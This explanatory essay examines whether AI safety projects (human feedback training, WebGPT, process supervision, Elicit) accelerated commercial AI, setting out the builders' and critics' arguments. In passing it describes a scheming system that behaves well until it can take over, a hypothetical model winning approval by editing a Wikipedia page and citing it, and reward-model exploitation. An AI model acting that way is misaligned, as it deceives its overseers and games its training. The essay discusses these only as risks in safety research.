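# Truthfulness and research-assistant AI projects: what they promised for safety and what followed

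## The four projects and how a spillover is judged

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at three organisations built AI methods and tools that they presented at least partly as safety work. The organisations were OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released the chatbot ChatGPT; DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London; and Ought, a much smaller non-profit laboratory that wanted machines to help people reason. Four of their projects have been disputed ever since: training language models on people's judgments (human feedback), a question-answering system that browses the web (WebGPT), checking a model's reasoning step by step (process supervision), and a research assistant (Elicit). Companies now sell products that use these methods or closely resemble these tools. Some people in AI safety regard that as a success. Others think the projects mainly made AI more useful and more profitable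 sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

A project's stated rationale is what its authors said, before anyone knew the outcome, about why they were doing it and what benefits and risks they expected. A spillover is an effect on general AI capability, products, investment or the public that was not the project's stated purpose. Spillovers are hard to avoid in this field because a model that makes fewer things up and does what people ask is also a better product.

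### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. They have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point, and adjust its internal numbers so that the right token becomes slightly more likely next time. GPT-3, the OpenAI model underneath both WebGPT and the first instruction-following models, was pre-trained this way. Such a model has learned a great deal but is still awkward to use. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a raw model may well continue a question with three more questions, since web pages contain lists of questions.

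Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. Ouyang and colleagues did it in three steps.

The first step is imitation. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and the developers train the model to reproduce them. This works, but somebody has to write every answer, and it isn't obvious how a model could do much better than people by copying them.

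Next comes the reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two outputs people prefer. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, which is quicker than writing one, and the developers fit the network to those rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores have to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

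The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when one response leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Chess ratings work in much the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this formula for video clips of a machine's behaviour, and later work applied it to text.

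The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The method is practical because no person reads these answers. A limited number of human judgments is used to train the reward model, which then scores many thousands of answers in place of humans. The reward model is an imperfect substitute, and a model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well without being good. Fitting a reward model to human judgments and then training against its scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

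Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. They generate, say, 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called rejection sampling or best-of-n. It leaves the model unchanged but takes more computing for every answer. The best version of WebGPT worked this way, as did OpenAI's main experiments on process supervision, so neither should be counted as a success of reinforcement learning.

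### The four projects

Human feedback began with simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017) argued that inferring a goal from people's choices is safer than writing it by hand, because a handwritten goal is often a crude proxy or slightly wrong, and either fault can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour. An evaluator watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time, a simulated figure had learned to do a backflip. DeepMind's safety team were partners in the project and published their own account, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017). OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language, first to continue and summarise text and then, in March 2022, to follow instructions in general. Ouyang and colleagues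 named the resulting models InstructGPT and described the work as a project of OpenAI's alignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) followed on 30 November. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data, and ChatGPT became the most prominent AI product in the world.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each turn the model received a written summary of its current state, including the question and the visible part of the page, and issued one command: search Bing, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, go back, or stop. It then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted, with references. The team collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers.

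OpenAI's stated aim for WebGPT was truthfulness. It said that GPT-3 often made things up when a task needed obscure knowledge, and that citations let a human judge check a claim against a source instead of researching the question from scratch. WebGPT was therefore early work on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily judge unaided. Nakano and colleagues credited two safety researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, with suggesting the project. They also discussed the danger of giving a model live access to the web, which they thought was very low for a system this weak. Chatbots that search and cite sources have since become common, as have agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on websites.

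Process supervision judges each step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer and so can reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argued for judging steps because many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting or policy, have no available outcome to train on, and because a capable enough system may learn to game the measure where one exists. It placed WebGPT halfway between the two approaches, since WebGPT's search strategies were tuned to whatever produced well-rated answers. In November 2022, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the approaches at DeepMind on grade-school arithmetic. OpenAI repeated the comparison in May 2023 with a stronger model and harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues,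 2023), for which people labelled 800,000 individual steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, later became prominent products. It is far from clear how much they owe to process supervision, because Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward model that judged the solutions and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them.

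Elicit was Ought's attempt to put the idea to use. Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, had earlier described the problem as how to handle open-ended questions, such as whether to have a particular medical procedure, that have no clear metric to train against. Ought's stated mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning", and it built Elicit first for reviews of scientific literature. Ought's usual example was a person wondering whether to take iron supplements. The process would clarify the question, search for papers, check each one for a similar population, a randomised design and a tolerable risk of bias, discard those that failed and summarise the rest. A person can inspect each step because it makes sense by itself. Elicit became a separate company in 2023 and now competes with research tools from much larger firms.

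| Project | Stated rationale | Later product |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017 (OpenAI and DeepMind); March 2022 for InstructGPT | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| WebGPT | December 2021 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 |
| Process supervision | April 2022 (Ought); November 2022 (DeepMind); May 2023 (OpenAI) | OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, September 2024 |
| Elicit | April 2022 | Elicit as a separate company, September 2023 |

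The links across the rows differ in strength. OpenAI said which method it used for ChatGPT, and Elicit is the same tool in both columns. For WebGPT and process supervision, the dates show only the order of events.

### Four kinds of spillover

People who say that a safety project "accelerated AI" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The clearest kind of spillover is a method that others reuse. Reuse is fairly easy to document because papers cite earlier work and companies sometimes describe their training. But it is weak evidence that the method was important, since a company may reuse a method because it was already available, when something else would have worked nearly as well.

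A project can also make a product viable by turning a model that interests researchers into one that the public will use. The right comparison is with the next-best way of making the model usable, which for ChatGPT would be something like training the model to imitate good conversations, without a reward model. Comparing ChatGPT with raw GPT-3 would credit human feedback with everything else that changed between the two, including a better underlying model and a free chat window.

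A successful product also attracts investment and competitors, which is usually critics' main worry. This effect is the hardest to attribute to the method, because the product's success also depends on its interface, price, timing and the decision to release it.

The last kind is a norm or precedent, a change in what developers and users treat as normal. Some safety researchers wanted such a change. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. It argued for starting early, partly because the first standards might persist for decades. WebGPT, which drew on that paper, set a precedent for citing sources, but also for connecting a model to the live web during training. Nakano and colleagues wrote that the burden of proof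 for such access should rise as models grow more capable, but other developers could give their models web access without being as cautious.

Commercial uptake is a spillover in the strict sense only if it was not part of a project's plan. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics, and described this as a benefit because it might lead more developers to adopt the method. Since adoption was part of the plan, only effects beyond it, such as faster progress in AI generally, count as spillovers.

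### Why coming first is not the same as causing

ChatGPT used human feedback, an earlier technique, but ChatGPT might have come out just as soon without the 2017 project. A spillover should therefore be judged by the project's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, including the same thing happening later. This effect depends heavily on replaceability, the degree to which others would soon have done the same work anyway.

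In a hypothetical case, a safety team publishes a training technique in January. If nobody else was close, the technique would have appeared in July without the team, so the project brought it forward by six months. If a rival laboratory would have published it in April, the counterfactual effect is three months. If the rival had only an even chance of succeeding in April, with July as the fallback, the expected effect is four and a half months (half of three plus half of six).

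The effect on products can be smaller still. Suppose a chatbot needs both the technique and a strong pre-trained model, and the model isn't ready until March. The project then lets the chatbot appear in March instead of April, when the rival's technique would have arrived. The technique came three months sooner, but the chatbot comes only one month sooner. If the model isn't ready until May, the project doesn't speed up the chatbot at all.

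This assumes the rival was working independently. If the rival took up the problem only because it had read the safety team's earlier papers, then without the team the rival would not have worked on it either, and the estimate goes back to six months.

In real cases, it is hard to tell whether someone else would soon have made the same advance. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that others had already learned reward functions from human feedback, and cited years of earlier work. They claimed to be new in making it work with modern deep learning on far more complex behaviour. The idea therefore looks replaceable, and the engineering less so. With process supervision, DeepMind published six months before OpenAI, which looks like a case of a rival close behind. But Ought thanked Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind for discussions and comments, Uesato and colleagues cited Ought's argument, and Lightman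 and colleagues at OpenAI built on the DeepMind paper, so the three laboratories were not three independent chances of discovery.

So anyone making an estimate also has to specify which work they assume never happened. If OpenAI alone had dropped human feedback after 2017, DeepMind would still have had the method, since its researchers helped to invent it. Without the joint project, both laboratories would have lost their head start. If nobody had worked on the problem for safety reasons, the delay could have been longer still, though commercial researchers would have had growing reasons to fill the gap as language models improved.

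The same subtraction applies to the benefits. If a rival would have published in April, then safety researchers who built on the technique also gained only three months. A defender who discounts the project's harms because it was replaceable must discount its benefits for the same reason. The harms and benefits may not cancel exactly, because the rival's work might have been different. For example, a commercial team might have produced an equally profitable method but been less interested in where it fails.

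## The builders' case: safety gains worth a small acceleration

The people who built these systems say they brought powerful AI forward by very little and got a good deal of safety in return. Few of them claim to have had no effect on the pace of AI. Their safety claim rests on four largely independent arguments, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### Truthful AI and public knowledge

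Evans and colleagues start from the worry that a system trained to make sales will tend to choose, from the many fluent sentences it can produce, whichever lead to a sale, true or not, even if nobody intends to deceive. Such a system could hold millions of personal conversations at once. It could also mislead only people who don't know the subject, so that those able to expose a falsehood never hear it.

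False statements from an AI can harm both people who believe them and people who don't. Those who believe them act on them. For example, a patient may go without treatment because an insurer's AI wrongly says that the policy doesn't cover it. People who have learned to be suspicious usually can't tell which statements are false, so they reject true ones as well. They could check everything, but that takes time and sometimes isn't possible. Evans and colleagues therefore want truthfulness to be widespread enough that people mostly don't need to check. They expect gains in science (a researcher could rely on an AI's review of the literature), in elections, and in trade between strangers. They suggest that the economic gain might reach tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030. That figure deserves little weight, since they took consultants' forecasts for AI as a whole and assumed that truthfulness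 would add a small fraction.

Evans and colleagues also argue that truthfulness would reduce, though not eliminate, one extreme risk. Some safety researchers fear a treacherous turn, in which a system whose goals differ from its makers' behaves well while they can still correct it, and stops once they can't. Watching its behaviour beforehand wouldn't reveal those goals, but people could ask a truthful system whether there is any situation in which it would knowingly act against their wishes. A scheming system should in some sense know that there is, since it is behaving well only to survive until it can take over, so answering "no" would be false. However, a truthful system might refuse to answer or might not understand its own workings, and it could still do harm in other ways, such as by hacking into bank accounts.

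The empirical premise is that training a model to be accurate about things people can check also makes it accurate about things they can't, above all its own intentions. If a model became steadily more reliable on history and medicine but no more reliable about itself, that would be strong evidence against the premise. Evans and colleagues took this possibility seriously, and thought that making a system truthful about its internal workings might require comparable progress in inspecting those workings directly.

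The safety gain also depends on whether people keep checking what AI tells them. Suppose one in ten of an AI's statements is false, and people act on one in ten without checking. About 1% of its statements then mislead someone. If developers cut falsehoods to one in fifty but people come to act on eight in ten statements without checking, that share rises to 1.6%. Evans and colleagues accepted that trust could make the remaining falsehoods more damaging, but they expected total harm to fall anyway and recommended extra checks where the stakes are high. Their expectation is a forecast about human behaviour, and records of how often users check what they are told could refute it.

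Even if both premises hold, most of the social benefits, such as better elections, depend on truthful AI being used nearly everywhere, not just in one laboratory's research model. So the argument supports a project like WebGPT much more as a step towards a general standard than as something valuable by itself.

### Practice for harder problems

Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's authors, gave a different reason for building it. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022) presents building truthful language models as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can. Aligning a system means making it try to do what people want.

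Hilton wanted a warm-up to meet three conditions. Researchers should plausibly be able to reach its goal within a few years. Pursuing it should naturally lead to projects that look helpful for aligning AGI. And it should have a similar structure to the final problem, because nobody can predict where several years of research will lead, and if the two problems are alike, even the unplanned projects will probably be useful.

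Making language models truthful resembles aligning AGI in several ways. Language models were the closest systems to AGI in breadth, and rare failures matter in both cases. Training a system to win people's approval is not expected to be enough for AGI, and Hilton reported that WebGPT already showed signs of this approach breaking down. A negligent falsehood is also a small alignment failure, whereas an ordinary mistake may only show ignorance.

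He also required the system to be competitive, meaning about as good as the best other systems of its time. He argued that an aligned AGI will have to be competitive too, because people will use the dangerous system if the safe one is much less useful. The requirement also rules out an easy way to succeed, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a negligent falsehood. But a team that meets it has, by definition, built one of the most useful systems in the world and may have shown others how to do the same. Defenders of this approach can't reasonably call the commercial spillover an accident, because the specification requires a competitive system.

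Hilton knew that choosing an ambitious goal had drawbacks. It builds more skill and infrastructure, but looks more like ordinary AI development. The alternative was to pick tasks to test one particular safety method, which keeps researchers focused and makes it less likely that somebody else would have done the project anyway. He leaned slightly towards testing methods, and thought it plausible that such projects were the most valuable ones to add at the time.

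"I think most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice," he told the science writer Chris Patrick for the *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, published after ChatGPT's release. He imagined a far more capable successor that learns to win approval by editing a Wikipedia page and then citing it. By this argument, it is better to find out how training for approval goes wrong while models can't do that.

This argument works only if lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. One commenter on Hilton's proposal worried that researchers would reach 98% honest answers with familiar methods, call the alignment problem 98% solved, and neglect the remaining cases. The commenter thought the whole problem lay in those cases, which are unlike anything in training. Hilton proposed to search for tasks the model fails on and train on those. The commenter replied that more labelled examples would only extend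 the training data to a few more cases. Another commenter suggested that methods for keeping simple AI honest might stop working as it gets smarter, much as children stop believing in Santa.

Hilton wrote that the case for these projects is strongest if transformative AI is ten to forty years away, resembles modern deep learning, arrives gradually and doesn't need vastly more theory to align. He added that practice is worth more if the list of known risks is incomplete, presumably because broad skills help with dangers nobody has yet described. A sudden jump in capability would greatly weaken the case, since researchers would have little chance to notice serious misalignment while it was still harmless. So would a series of new models that each needed largely new safety methods.

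### Basic methods before ambitious ones

Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI until the start of 2021, wrote in January 2023 that he still thought the work worthwhile because other safety research depended on it. He had never expected plain human feedback to be enough, and was more interested in scalable oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. But debate still trains a model on expensive human judgments. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training impractical for mundane reasons, so they had no interest in what might go wrong with it later.

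So somebody had to get the simple version working. Researchers could then see where it failed instead of arguing about where it might fail. They could also make a better case for harder research, because it is hard to persuade people that human feedback won't fix a speculative problem when nobody has tried human feedback or seen the problem. Christiano thought the engineering experience would carry over even to quite different methods. He feared that a safety community that avoided every project that might make AI useful would later be bad at implementing its own ideas.

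An early start on human feedback helps only if work on the harder methods can begin soon afterwards, and much of the evidence against that comes from Christiano. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work didn't do well with GPT-3 either, and seemed to start working only later. Christiano considered this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, because safety researchers could have waited for other people to develop human feedback and spent the time on methods that suit smaller models. They did gain infrastructure and experience by starting early, but their head start was a good deal smaller than claimed.

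### Adoption without coercion

A safety method achieves nothing if developers don't use it. The alignment tax is what a developer gives up, in performance or money, to make a system safer. When the tax is large, rivals who skip the method gain an advantage, and it takes law or agreement to get everyone to use it. When the tax is zero, or negative because the safer method also works better, developers adopt the method out of self-interest, even if they don't care about safety or are in countries with no AI law. OpenAI made this argument for process supervision, and Hilton's demand for competitiveness is consistent with it.

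Companies will probably adopt profitable methods, but the profitable part of a method may not be the part that makes systems safe. Evans and colleagues argued that markets would probably supply too little truthfulness. Customers can't detect every falsehood, so they can't easily pay to avoid them. Much of the benefit is general trust, which goes to the public rather than the buyer. Research on truthful systems also helps every developer, so each has too little reason to fund it. Evans and colleagues compared this to corruption, which is common in many countries even though customers would presumably rather deal with honest firms.

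Self-interest should therefore lead companies to adopt mainly the parts of a method that customers can see. A company has good reason to make its model cite sources, because users notice citations, but less reason to make sure that each source supports the claim. The adoption argument fails wherever developers keep the visible parts of a method and drop the rest.

It is also hard to reconcile with replaceability, because the more profitable a method is, the more likely a commercial team would soon have found it without help. The argument works best for methods that looked unpromising until someone made them work. Human feedback fits that description fairly well, if Christiano's memory of opinion before 2017 is right.

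### Why Christiano expected little harm

The safety gains would be worth little if the work had brought dangerous AI much closer, but Christiano doubted that it had. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less when many are already working on something, so any progress they cause by accident should be a small part of the total. This is a sensible starting guess, though Christiano allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn it. A bottleneck would be one such detail. If one missing piece is keeping capable models from becoming a product, ten people who supply it may matter more than a thousand who improve what already works.

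He also thought that other people would have developed human feedback anyway. In his view, it was not very important commercially at first, and as it became more important, it became more certain that someone would develop it. The best evidence for this would be laboratories that arrived at the method independently. If unconnected laboratories had a strong commercial reason to use it but did not do so for years, that would be strong evidence against his view.

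Christiano's most unusual argument concerns an overhang, a stock of unused potential that can be released all at once. If the underlying models improve every year whether or not anyone knows how to make them helpful, human feedback lets the public see a somewhat better assistant each year. Without it, people see an awkward text generator for five years and conclude that AI can't do much, until somebody finds the missing method and five years of progress arrive in a few months. By similar reasoning, he would much rather see transformative AI arrive when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because low spending leaves room for a sudden increase.

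Christiano expected the great majority of effective safety research to happen once people have systems close to being dangerous, because those systems can exhibit deception and other failures worth studying. On this view, a year of delay at an early stage would add a fairly unproductive year of research, and faster progress afterwards would shorten the productive period. He compared holding back useful methods to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

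The overhang argument holds only if models improve at roughly the same rate whether or not a method is held back, which is doubtful. Companies pay for larger models partly with the revenue and investment that useful products attract. If holding back a method also slows the growth of the underlying models, less potential builds up and the later jump is smaller. Changes in spending on large models after a successful product are therefore good evidence. If spending leaps, the method has helped to create the capability it was supposed to reveal gradually. Christiano claimed only that effects of this kind would cancel most of the benefit of delay, so even on his account delay has some benefit.

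Hilton was asked about a related possibility, that someone suddenly finds a way to train very smart systems without enormous investment. He found it scary but not very likely.

### Replaceable and important at once

A critic who replied to Christiano thought that the defenders of human feedback were being inconsistent. They said their work did little harm because others would have done it anyway. But in two years of arguing with such people, the critic had also heard them say that their work made a real difference and might well not have happened without them.

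Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to do it. He saw value in doing it sooner, so that research on the next problem could start, and in giving developers a clean method for changing a model's goal by changing its reward, rather than improvised fixes. He added that his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially.

That last point makes the reply coherent, because a head start doesn't speed up a product whose underlying model isn't ready, but safety researchers may be able to use it at once. However, the harder methods Christiano had in mind turned out to need stronger models too, so the researchers were partly waiting for the same thing as the companies.

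The claim that safety-motivated researchers built WebGPT differently than a commercial team would have is a separate one and needs its own evidence. Hilton said he would not have expected a purely commercial version to rely nearly as much on human feedback. If commercial teams working independently settled on much the same design, this defence would be very weak.

### What the builders conceded

Hilton acknowledged the main objection before ChatGPT existed. He granted that his approach made safety research more like ordinary capabilities work, so similar work was more likely to happen anyway. He also granted that because truthful models are economically valuable, the research was more likely to do harm by increasing investment in scaling AI. He didn't think this was a major concern, but he called for special caution in deciding what to publish and deploy, and asked readers to tell him if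 the direction was "horribly mistaken".

Such caution depends on who is in charge. Hilton, who had recommended it, spent the first half of 2022 developing a chat version of WebGPT and handed it to his co-author John Schulman when he left OpenAI. According to the *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, it eventually became ChatGPT. Hilton was working elsewhere by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Evans and colleagues were less worried. They expected work on truthfulness to advance technical capabilities and judged this broadly desirable, mainly because the advances could help alignment research. They also counted it as a benefit that people who trust AI will use it more, though critics might well see this as a drawback, since heavier use funds faster development. They did not list faster AI development among the drawbacks of well-made standards, which they said were the loss of some useful falsehoods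 (such as white lies), rare but larger harms from misplaced trust, and the expense of compliance and enforcement.

Christiano made his concessions two months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't count as forecasts, although he said he had held the underlying views since 2015. He denied that progress in human feedback is automatically progress in alignment, and he later guessed that his work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thought his critics had chosen the wrong target, and that the stronger complaint was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all.

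## The critics' case: a large acceleration that could be seen coming

Critics of these projects mostly accept that the builders were trying to make AI safer. They object that customers pay for the same qualities the builders pursued, accuracy and doing what users ask, so the research advanced commercial AI.

### Why safer models sell better

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks and attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, has been making this argument for several years. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) compares ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that quickly learned racial slurs from its users. If ChatGPT had behaved like that, he wrote, AI would still be getting minor mentions deep inside the newspapers. Alignment work, he argued, had made AI more attractive to customers, easier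 for other companies to build on, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments. He likened alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so a reliable mechanism prevents accidents but also makes a nuclear arsenal possible.

This argument establishes the direction of the effect but gives little idea of its size. An assistant that makes half as many mistakes might attract only a few more users. But if companies won't let a model answer their customers until it makes fewer than two mistakes per hundred answers, going from two mistakes to one opens a whole market. A small research project can then have a large commercial effect.

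Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls this kind of work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety techniques that companies have a commercial reason to develop within a few years. He believes that nearly all the alignment work at the leading laboratories also serves their business goals. That makes it plausible that the work affected products, but it also suggests that the safety researchers were replaceable. If Tay's failure gave companies a strong reason to want better-behaved chatbots, as Nielsen thinks, somebody would probably have developed training with human feedback or a substitute anyway. Critics who say the acceleration was large therefore also have to show that the market would have been slow to produce these techniques.

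### Truthfulness and honesty

Some critics thought that researchers could get much of the safety with less of the spillover by aiming for honesty instead of truthfulness. Evans defined both terms in *Truthful and honest AI*, which invited research proposals. A system is truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. It would be truthful but not honest if it said the Earth is round because that answer scores better on science quizzes.

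Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who had given Evans comments on that document, used the distinction in a list of open problems he published with Thomas Woodside in 2022. They treated truthfulness as a mixture of accuracy, calibration and honesty. (A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.) They argued that making a model more accurate is the same as making it more capable in general. They chose honesty as the goal to avoid "capabilities externalities", their term for the side effects of safety research on general AI capability.

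A model might believe the right answer to 90 of 100 questions but, on 20 of those, give users a false answer they would rather hear, so that it answers only 70 truthfully. Training it to be honest could raise that to 90 without teaching it anything. Getting beyond 90 would require teaching it more, which is ordinary AI development. Even the first improvement has commercial value, because customers notice only that more of the answers are right. So aiming at honesty reduces the spillover but doesn't remove it.

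Research on honesty alone can look very different from product development. Evans described an experiment, proposed by Christiano, in which researchers train a model to translate German, Spanish and French into English. They then train it to answer questions honestly about the German and Spanish, such as whether a speaker seems angry, and test whether it is also honest about the French. They want to learn whether the model will report what it already understands in a language where nobody has trained it to be honest, not to improve its French. The builders' hope that a truthful model would also be truthful about its own intentions depends on a similar transfer.

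Honesty is hard to work on, however, because nobody can check it without knowing what the model believes. Evans imagined GPT-3 correctly predicting that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson "no". Even then, it is hard to say what would show whether GPT-3 knows that the answer is "yes". People can at least check truthfulness against the world, so it is a more practical target for a team that needs to collect thousands of human judgments.

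A commenter on Hendrycks and Woodside's list replied that truthfulness has safety benefits of its own. Truthful models could counter propaganda and automated persuasion, and might help identify bots. Several proposals for scalable oversight also need a way to verify claims. In debate, for example, a judge who can't tell which claims are true may reward the more persuasive debater, even if that debater is lying.

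The same commenter agreed that honesty was the less risky choice, and suggested that researchers working on debate should make do with the accuracy models already had. They could improve it later if other parts of AI advanced quickly. WebGPT was both a study of how people check answers and an attempt to make GPT-3 more accurate. On the commenter's advice, the first aim would have been easier to defend than the second.

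### Removing obstacles to commercial use

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of this argument took place, and was the critic who accused Christiano of inconsistency. He thought the projects had done more than make AI a little more attractive, because human feedback helped to remove a bottleneck that was keeping AI from commercial use. If so, Christiano's starting guess that a small group of safety researchers would cause only a small part of AI progress does not fit this case.

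Habryka recalled making this argument for about two years before ChatGPT came out. He thought Christiano had answered that if human feedback were such a bottleneck, more people trying to advance AI would already be working on it, but said he might be misremembering. That answer assumes companies can recognise what is holding them back. Before 2017, the common opinion was that such training was impractical. Companies that shared this opinion would have neglected the method however profitable it was, so their neglect is weak evidence that it wasn't a bottleneck.

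After ChatGPT's release, Habryka guessed that its success was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He made that guess with hindsight, but he had made a related judgment three months before the release. In August 2022, in the discussion under Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Christiano argued that WebGPT's direct harm was too small to matter much compared with whether its team could have done more useful safety research. He said the harm would become relevant if the team was shortening timelines (the time left until powerful AI arrives) much more efficiently than the average AI researcher.

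Habryka thought the acceleration was large. He judged that over the previous five years the average OpenAI researcher had been about ten times as efficient at shortening timelines as one at DeepMind, and about a hundred times as efficient as one at most other AI organisations, such as Facebook's laboratory. He placed WebGPT towards the worse end of OpenAI's work. He thought it seemed close to commercial use and could greatly increase the economic returns from AI, and he expected it to lead other developers to build agents that browse the web.

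Those multiples are Habryka's own judgment. He gave no calculation for them, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure how many days a laboratory has brought powerful AI forward. They are also rates per researcher, so a laboratory with ten times OpenAI's staff and a tenth of the effect per researcher would have had the same total effect. And because they cover everyone at OpenAI, including the people who trained GPT-3, they don't measure how much of the acceleration came from work done for safety. Habryka's claim that WebGPT was close to commercial use is the useful part of his comment as a forecast, because later events could prove it wrong.

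Christiano's own numbers are no more certain. He later made what he called a wild guess that his work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the hundred people who most accelerated AI, but not one of the top ten. He put his contribution at a few tenths of a percent. 0.3% of four years is about four days, which fits his estimate of a few days.

The two men's estimates conflict less than they appear to, because somebody among the top hundred in a field of many thousands is far more effective than the average researcher, and Habryka said roughly the same of OpenAI's staff. They still disagree about how much the acceleration mattered. Christiano thought bringing a public awakening like ChatGPT forward by a week was not a major harm, because people were doing so little in 2018 to reduce the risks from AI that a week then was worth little.

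They also agreed on much of the mechanism. Christiano said in the August 2022 discussion that almost all acceleration comes either from products that attract money and excitement or from building larger models. He doubted that WebGPT accounted for even 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% a more reasonable starting point, since the project was using 4 to 5% of OpenAI's research staff. Christiano replied that he had meant direct risk, and that if indirect effects counted too, such as helping OpenAI to raise money, his estimate would move back towards WebGPT's share of OpenAI's activities. The critics' argument is mainly about indirect effects, so Christiano granted most of their point about WebGPT's share of the risk. His reply leaves open whether OpenAI's success was as dangerous as they believed.

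Some evidence suggests that safety motives contributed to the larger models as well as to the products. Chris Olah and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. In a later conversation, Olah recalled that the work on scaling up language models took place within a safety team Amodei had started, and that the team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Amodei agreed. Their account supports Christiano's view that critics should have complained about training language models rather than about human feedback. However, when a commenter claimed that GPT and human feedback had both begun as alignment strategies, Christiano said this was false.

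### Critics with different complaints

The critics object to several different things, and what would satisfy one of them might not satisfy another.

For critics who mainly object to the speed-up, it isn't enough that a project helps safety more than it helps AI development. *A note about differential technological development* holds that in most such cases the research does more harm than good. One difficulty is that "more" can be measured in percentages or in years. Suppose making AI safe needs another 10 years of work and dangerous AI is 25 years away. A project that does 10% of the remaining safety work saves one year. If it also does 8% of the remaining work towards dangerous AI, it brings the danger two years closer. The project helped safety more in percentage terms, but it leaves one year less to spare.

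A commenter on the note added that most of the ways such research might help safety haven't happened yet. People can therefore reason their way to almost any conclusion, and they tend to favor their own work. The critics have the same problem, because their estimates of harm also depend on events that haven't happened.

Other critics fear that human feedback creates a false sense of safety. One described having been taken in by it as a junior alignment researcher, thinking it a fairly good solution to the problem of specifying what people want. This critic came to believe that it distracts researchers from the central problems, because training a model against bad outputs may leave it still capable of producing them. A related worry is that human feedback makes problems harder to study by removing their symptoms.

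Christiano answered that researchers who want to see the symptoms can still train models without human feedback. He also thought it far too optimistic to expect developers to look for a deep fix if they lost a superficial one, because they had many cruder fixes to try first. This is a good reply to the claim that human feedback prevented better research, but a weaker one to the worry that people outside the field will mistake a polite chatbot for a safe one.

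Adam Scholl made a different version of the complaint about Hilton's post, which set out to correct five misconceptions about OpenAI. Scholl thought that almost nobody held three of them. He argued that by rebutting weak versions of people's criticisms, the post seemed to answer critics without really doing so. He said the effect was much like "safetywashing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are, but he didn't accuse Hilton of intending it. This complaint is about how people describe a company, so better descriptions would resolve it, and it would apply even if human feedback had no effect on the pace of AI.

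Other critics object to the kind of system that these methods encourage. Reinforcement learning can make a model steer towards a high score instead of simply following the prompt. Christiano has said that when OpenAI trained a model to write text with positive sentiment, it treated wedding parties as the most positive subject and steered its stories to one whatever the prompt. These critics worry that a far more capable system would steer real events just as single-mindedly.

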